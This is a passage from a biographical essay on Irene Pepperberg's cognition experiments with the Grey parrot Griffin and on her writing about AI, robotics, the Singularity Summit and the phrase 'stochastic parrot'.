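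The experimenter showed the player two, three or four woollen pompoms of different colours and covered each with an opaque cup. She then swapped pairs of cups up to four times, held up a pompom of one colour and asked where its match was. Griffin answered by pecking at a cup, while the human players pointed to one. He learned the rules by watching two people play three rounds.

When the cups stayed still, Griffin made no mistakes and the adults were right more than 96 per cent of the time. Once the cups moved, he scored about as well as the adults or slightly better, except with four cups and three or four swaps, where he fell behind them. With four cups and three swaps he scored 62.5 per cent, just above the top of the range estimated for the children, 60.8 per cent. The children did not attempt four swaps. Pepperberg later told the Association for Psychological Science that Griffin had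 matched the Harvard undergraduates at four cups and three swaps, which slightly overstates the published result.

A later test suggests that he did worse on the hardest trials because he had trouble updating his memory, rather than because he was bored. Boredom was a possible cause because he had played three or four rounds a day for many months, and near the end he sometimes refused to take part when he saw four cups. Eleven months later, the researchers gave him more rounds with four cups and four swaps, and varied how many of the swaps involved the pompom he had to find. He was right every time when that pompom had not moved, and 75, 75, 33 and 58 per cent of the time when it had moved once, twice, three times and four times. A bored bird should have done equally badly however often the pompom moved, but the decline was uneven and the number of trials small.

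"A parrot beat Harvard students" is a poor summary of the result for two reasons. The adults had to say two digits aloud during each trial, to stop them from silently repeating the colours. Nobody could impose this on Griffin, who knew the colour labels and might have rehearsed them. He also had months of practice. Neither point invalidates his success, since he still had to follow the hidden pompoms.

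This experiment also answers Terrace's objection that something in view always guided Alex's responses, and does so better than the same/different tests. Griffin could see the cups and the sample pompom, but he had to work out the answer from hidden objects.

### The four-cup test

Inference by exclusion means working out where something is from information about where it is not. In the usual test, a researcher hides a treat in one of two cups and shows the animal that one is empty. Carey pointed out that an animal that picks the other cup may think only that the treat might be there, and choose that cup because no other is left. Most people assume the animal has reasoned that the treat must be there.

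Carey and a graduate student devised a test with four cups to separate these possibilities. The cups stand in two pairs, A and B on one side, C and D on the other, and the experimenter hides one treat in each pair behind a screen. She then shows the bird that A is empty. B must therefore hold a treat, while C and D each have an even chance of holding one. A bird that merely avoids the empty cup should choose equally among the other three and pick B only a third of the time.

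Two-and-a-half-year-olds choose at random, and even five-year-olds make some mistakes. Griffin chose B nearly every time. He could also have done this by following a simple habit, such as always picking the cup next to an empty one.

A second test, based on an idea from Thomas Suddendorf's group in Australia, makes this less likely. The experimenter shows the bird the treat in A, and the bird takes it. To get the other treat, it must avoid B and choose C or D, although it has not seen inside B. Monkeys perform at chance on this test and children do not really succeed until about five, but Griffin succeeded, Pepperberg told the Association for Psychological Science. A habit of picking the neighbour of an empty cup would not have helped him.

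### The argument over "wait"

Griffin also took a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for something better. The experimenter put a less desirable food in a cup within Griffin's reach, said "wait", and stood several feet away with a cup of something he liked more. The delays varied at random, and he could eat the food in front of him at any time. He waited for up to 15 minutes.

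He did much worse when the reward for waiting was more of the same food. Pepperberg and a colleague, Rosenberger, then taught him that each token in a cup stood for a piece of cashew. In *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, Rössler and Auersperg (2022) describe how he chose between two tokens and three, or three and four, with delays of 10 seconds to 15 minutes. He waited on most trials. Pepperberg attributes this to tokens being less tempting than nuts, though in a later study he also managed to wait for real nuts.

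Other parrots have shown far less patience. Greys in one earlier experiment waited only two or three seconds. In a study by Désirée Brucks and her colleagues, a rotating disc brought a poorer food within reach first and a better one later, and the longest any Grey waited was about 50 seconds. Brucks's group and other researchers suggested that Griffin had an advantage because "wait" was a trained command.

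Pepperberg objected that nobody had trained Griffin to wait. He had learned the word "wait" as a child does, from situations such as waiting for his cooked grain to cool. She also criticised the disc study for training its own birds. They began each session with demonstrations in which they had no choice but to wait, the delays grew longer in steps as they succeeded, and coloured food holders may have helped them predict what was coming.

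Brucks, Petelle and colleagues (2023), in *On the role of training in delay of gratification paradigms*, replied that repeatedly hearing a word before a delay creates an association, whether or not anyone intends it as training. Nobody had recorded how Griffin learned "wait", so nobody could say whether or when the association had become a concept. Either way, he was given a spoken instruction he already knew, which made his test different from every other test of this kind on animals. They accepted that their own demonstrations were a form of training, but said that birds without Griffin's background needed the demonstrations to understand the task. They would also have expected general improvement over repeated trials if practice explained the results, but found none.

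Brucks and her colleagues are right that Griffin's 15 minutes and their birds' 50 seconds cannot be compared directly. But Pepperberg has the better case that "wait" was more than a simple command to Griffin. In the token study, he seldom waited if the cup within reach already held more tokens. If he heard "wait" on those trials too, he was weighing the rewards and not just obeying. This does not prove that he has a concept of waiting, which would require a record of how he learned the word and tests in quite different situations.

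### After Harvard

The laboratory had left Harvard by late 2020. Griffin and Athena, a younger female who had joined him there in 2013, moved into a bedroom at a research assistant's home. The assistant had agreed to house them for eight weeks, but they stayed for 18 months. Distancing rules allowed only one person with the birds at a time, which ruled out the usual two-person model/rival training. Pepperberg tried having a former student appear by Skype, but the birds did not treat her as real, much like the young parrots in Arizona that had learned nothing from video.

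In *Inside Pepperberg's Lab*, Pepperberg described using Griffin as Athena's model instead. Pepperberg showed him cards with coloured lines of different lengths and asked, "What color smaller?" On one card the answer was blue, and before Griffin could speak, Athena shouted "ooooo", which was close to her version of "blue" at the time. Athena got the nut, which annoyed Griffin, and two questions later neither bird would answer.

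The laboratory is now in a rented apartment in Somerville, near Boston. Athena died on 11 September 2025, aged 12, during a veterinary procedure. She had an inherited disorder that had blocked some of her arteries by about 90 per cent, according to Lafeber's *From Laughter To Lessons* (2025). Pepperberg also works with Pepper and Franco, two Greys who live with their owner, partly to find out whether birds outside a laboratory can provide equally good data. The Alex Foundation lists inference and computer interfaces for animals among her recent research topics.

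The American Psychological Association's division for experimental psychology gave Pepperberg its 2025 lifetime achievement award. In 2026 she was a finalist for the Coller-Dolittle Prize, which rewards research on communication with animals. Julie Elie won the main award of $100,000 for work on zebra finches, and the committee gave Pepperberg a special $10,000 prize for her lifetime's work. Griffin, now about 31, is the only parrot left in her laboratory.

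## Talks to roboticists and futurists, and writing on AI, 2001 to 2026

In 2001, while at the MIT Media Lab, Pepperberg wrote *Lessons from Cognitive Ethology* for a robotics workshop in Lund, Sweden. The paper drew on experiments in which she had removed parts of the model/rival technique. Because its readers wanted to build machines that learn, she had to explain what a parrot could do that a computer could not, and why this should matter to programmers.

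### The Lund paper

IBM built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only to play chess. Pepperberg argued that computers could learn to solve new problems only if these closely resembled ones they had already solved. They could not yet form new abstract ideas, or combine what they knew about language, a situation and people's feelings to solve an unfamiliar problem, as any normal young child does.

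She compared these machines to animals trained by conditioning. One of her examples was a monkey that learns to pick the odd object out of three. It can do this with objects it has never seen, so it has learned a fairly general rule. But if the experimenter starts rewarding it for picking one of the two matching objects, it cannot quickly switch. An animal capable of what Pepperberg called advanced learning has several rules and chooses the one that fits. She accepted that learning probably starts with association, but thought association alone would never produce insight.

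Parrots, like computers, do not come prepared to learn a human language. But parrots have desires, as children do, and Pepperberg proposed that these lead them to form and test ideas about the world. Parrots also learn from others, a skill that children take time to master. If an experimenter names a toy she is holding while a child of about 10 months plays with a different one, the child is likely to attach the name to its own toy. By 18 months, the child looks to see what the experimenter is holding. Pepperberg suspected that recognising other people as sources of information speeds up the learning of labels, which is slow at first, in both parrots and children.

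Her evidence for this in parrots came largely from their behaviour outside training sessions. One bird that had learned "grey" later said "grape", "grate", "grain", "chain" and "cane", and the trainers rewarded each word with a suitable object. Another went from "spoon" to "spool" and "school". Birds that knew "wool" as the label for a woollen pompom would pull at a trainer's sweater and say "wool". If a bird called an almond a "cork", the trainers suggested "cork nut". Pepperberg called this "guided invention" and distinguished it from trial and error.

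The distinction is less clear than she made it. "Spool" stayed in the bird's repertoire because the trainers could easily reward it, and "school" became rarer because they could not, as a behaviourist would predict. The sweater is better evidence, since the bird could usually have used three or four other labels. But Pepperberg does not report how often a bird tugged at something and said the wrong thing.

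She also considered that the change to faster learning might happen simply because the brain matures. Even then, she replied, the change would not be unique to humans, because parrots go through it with a very differently organised brain. This reply does not help a programmer much, because if brain growth causes most of the change, the rules of good teaching explain less than she hoped.

Pepperberg recommended studying birds partly because they learn slowly. Children pick up language so fast that researchers can hardly follow the steps, and depriving an infant of normal teaching as an experiment would be unethical. She hoped to find out how a parrot gets beyond learning by association, and so uncover rules that programmers could adapt. She left that work to roboticists, and the paper contains no algorithm. It ends with questions, including whether a computer would have to become self-aware,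 or in some sense a social creature, before anything like model/rival training could work on it.

### Can a robot explain an animal?

The Lund paper applied lessons from animals to machines. In *The conundrum of correlation and causation*, a short commentary with a 2001 copyright date, Pepperberg (2002) considered whether machines can teach us about animals. She agreed that biology can inspire better robots, but doubted that we can learn how an animal works from a robot that behaves like it, because the two may do the same thing for different reasons.

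She named several things that robot models, especially models of learning, left out. One was exaptation, in which evolution puts an existing feature to a new use, as probably happened when feathers that had kept animals warm became useful for flight. An engineer who designs a robot for a task doesn't have to work around features that evolved for something else. The models also omitted limits on computing capacity, much of the complexity of real biology, and learning by observation, which was how her parrots learned best.

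### The claim about computers, 25 years later

Pepperberg's account of what computers could not do was reasonable in 2001, but it is now out of date. In July 2025, AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. That score would have earned a human contestant a gold medal. The problems are new each year and require full proofs, so the models could not have succeeded by looking up answers or repeating a method their programmers had supplied.

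Her explanation of why computers fell short also looks weaker now. She thought that stimulus-response training could not produce broad generalisation. But today's large language models generalise widely, and their training is closer to conditioning than to anything the Lund paper recommended. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text and being corrected, and then by receiving rewards for good answers. They also learn from recorded text, although Alo and Kyaaro learned no labels from recordings.

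A defender of Pepperberg could reply that people wrote the text for one another, so it is full of questions, answers and corrections, and that people also rate the models' answers during later training. This is true and may partly explain why the method works, but the models got most of this from a record of other people's exchanges, while her parrots needed someone in the room. Her own commentary also implies that the success of language models shows what a machine can learn this way, not how a parrot learns.

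Her hope that something like model/rival training might work on a computer has held up better. A large language model can often handle a new case of a task without further training if the prompt includes a few worked examples. This is a little like a parrot watching someone else answer. But the model may also copy mistakes in the examples, whereas Pepperberg's trainers made mistakes on purpose to teach the bird to avoid them.

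### The Singularity Summit of 2010

Pepperberg had also begun to address people interested in the future of intelligence generally. In 2009, Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and other thinkers, asked what would change everything. In *Thinking Small*, Pepperberg (2009) answered that knowing exactly how the brain works would. She expected the explanation to lie in how brain tissues, chemicals and the environment interact, much as biologists had found that no single gene controls a trait by itself.

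In August 2010 she spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded this yearly conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. It regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. The "Singularity" is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than ours changes the world so much that old rules no longer apply. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in a 1993 paper.

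Vinge had considered making humans more intelligent as a route to the Singularity, alongside AI. Smarter people could build better technology, which could make them smarter again. The Institute's president, Michael Vassar, called this "the other route to the Singularity" and made it the theme for 2010, according to the press release in *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), so the programme included a lot of biology. The announced speakers included Joe Tsien, who had made rats and mice smarter by altering the molecular machinery of learning, and Ellen Heber-Katz, who studied mice that could regrow damaged tissue. The magician and sceptic James Randi spoke about scientific consensus.

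In talks on AI, Demis Hassabis argued for combining neuroscience with machine learning, and Shane Legg discussed how to measure intelligence of any kind. They founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman that same year. Legg's subject was close to Pepperberg's, since she had spent three decades working out how to test a nonhuman mind fairly.

The organisers introduced Pepperberg as author of *Alex & Me* and did not explain why they had invited her. They may have done so because the memoir was well known by then and the theme suited her, but this is a guess. Her appearance does not show that she expected a Singularity. A reader commenting on the announcement doubted that she did, and pointed out that many people at the Summit did not think one was imminent.

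Her talk was called "Nonhuman Intelligence: Where we are and where we're headed". In the abstract, she raised the need to understand animal minds before trying to enhance them. In her own experiments, Alex and Griffin both sometimes refused to cooperate, so if a drug or a changed gene raised a parrot's scores, researchers would have to find out whether the bird understood more or was only more willing to take the test.

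Pepperberg also asked whether enhanced animals would be our workers or our equals, and what legal status they would have. The law in most countries treats animals as property, and people already breed and train dogs for work without regarding them as equals. It would be much harder to treat an animal this way if it could discuss its working conditions. But making animals cleverer would not settle what we owe them, since we have duties to infants and to people with severe mental disabilities that do not depend on how well they reason.

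Her most original question was whether enhanced animals could test our readiness to treat human-like machines humanely. People who exploited a talking animal would probably treat a talking machine no better. The test is less informative if they treat the animal well. Hardly anyone doubts that a parrot can suffer, but people seriously disagree about whether a machine can, so someone might be kind to the animal and still see no reason to be kind to a computer.

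The abstract gives the questions Pepperberg brought to the Summit, but not how she answered them on stage. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes a video of her talk. MIRI also offers the audio. It has a transcript of Hassabis's talk, but not of hers.

### Animal welfare and messages to other stars

In 2016 Pepperberg spoke at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. She discussed Grey parrots and what research on them means for animal welfare. The topic suited the audience because many effective altruists give money to reduce the suffering of farmed animals, and most farmed land animals are chickens.

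Her findings apply most directly to captive parrots. A bird that tires of a fixed set of music clips, as Alex did, needs more than food and a clean cage. The results are harder to extend to poultry. Pepperberg had objected when scientists judged all birds by pigeons, and judging chickens by Grey parrots would repeat the mistake in the other direction. The case for treating chickens better also requires only that they can suffer, not that they are clever.

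Pepperberg is also on the advisory council of METI (Messaging Extraterrestrial Intelligence) International, a San Francisco non-profit that Douglas Vakoch founded in 2015. Most searches for intelligent life elsewhere only listen for signals, but METI also sends them. In October 2017 it transmitted a tutorial in science and mathematics from Norway towards Luyten's Star, just over 12 light years away. Its other advisers include linguists, astronomers, philosophers and researchers who have studied communication with animals.

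Someone who wants to talk to an alien has to communicate with a mind that evolved separately from ours, as a parrot's largely did. Pepperberg's experiments are not encouraging for METI's method, because her young parrots needed live teachers and METI's message is a recording. The exchange would also be slow, with no reply possible before the early 2040s. But aliens able to receive the message would presumably know some mathematics, which gives the senders a starting point that Pepperberg did not have with Alex.

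METI's critics worry more about the risk than the method. The science fiction writer David Brin has objected to small groups sending signals into a possibly dangerous cosmos without wider review or public consent. Pepperberg's place on the council shows that she is interested in the problem of communication, but not what she thinks about that danger.

### Using AI to decode animal signals

Some researchers now use AI to study what animals communicate to one another. They record many calls or gestures, along with what the animals were doing at the time, and have computers look for patterns that might reveal what the signals mean. In *What’s Sparking New Interest In Interspecies Communication?*, an essay for Lafeber, Pepperberg wrote that this makes a lot of sense in some ways, since people consider themselves the cleverest species yet have expected animals to learn human languages and have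 never fully worked out any animal's own system.

Her reservation comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Suppose you are learning an unfamiliar language. A small furry creature runs past and your guide says "gavagai". You might write down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "lunch", "vermin" or "my child's pet". More recordings of similar scenes may not settle which meaning is right, because all of them fit whenever a rabbit appears.

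Pepperberg's method offers a partial solution to this problem, because her trainers could check Alex's requests by handing him something else and seeing whether he refused it. Researchers in the wild can do a weaker version of this check by playing a recorded call when its usual cause is absent and watching how the animals react. AI can suggest which calls are worth testing, but researchers still have to do the experiments.

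### "Stochastic parrot"

On 22 July 2025, Lafeber published Pepperberg's essay *The Other AI*, whose title refers to avian intelligence. She called the essay "a bit of a rant" and wrote that she was extremely tired of hearing people in AI use "stochastic parrot" as an insult (Pepperberg, 2025).

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the term in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. They argued that a language model strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to their meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to text written by people. Pepperberg reports this central argument correctly, including the point that it applies even when a model's answers are sensible. But she suggests that useless output helped prompt the paper, which was mainly about the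 risks of building ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from the web.

Pepperberg makes a more important mistake in explaining the technology. She says a language model stores nearly everything it can read and picks the next word by how often a pattern occurs in its memory, but this describes an older and simpler kind of program. Counting works for common phrases, but most long sentences have never occurred before, so there are no earlier occurrences to count.

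A large language model instead contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, it receives a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The training program compares this with what came next and changes all the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. After very many such steps, the weights reflect patterns of grammar, fact and reasoning that the model can apply to new sentences. It can reproduce some passages from its training text, especially those that appeared often, but it does not keep a copy of all of that text.

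The mistake does little harm to Pepperberg's argument, because she was not trying to establish what language models can do. She declined to defend AI programs, calling some extremely helpful and a few perhaps seriously problematic. She wrote that she accepted about half of the suggestions that appeared as she typed and found the rest useless. In Lund she had told roboticists what computers lacked, but in this essay she objected only to the name.

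She has a good case about the name. If "parrot" means a creature that repeats sounds without understanding any of them, Alex's answers to "What's same?" show that the word does not fit every parrot. But parrots can also repeat sounds by rote, as Alex did with his string of Korean-style numbers. Pepperberg concedes that not all parrots use speech meaningfully and that much depends on their training and contact with people, though she adds that even untrained birds often connect phrases with events.

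The term "stochastic parrot" has also become less apt for AI programs. A program that writes correct proofs for new Olympiad problems is doing more than producing plausible sentences. But Bender and her colleagues were making a claim about meaning, which impressive results alone do not settle. Pepperberg had met the same difficulty in answering Euan Macphail, because no test score could remove his doubts about animals trained to use symbols.
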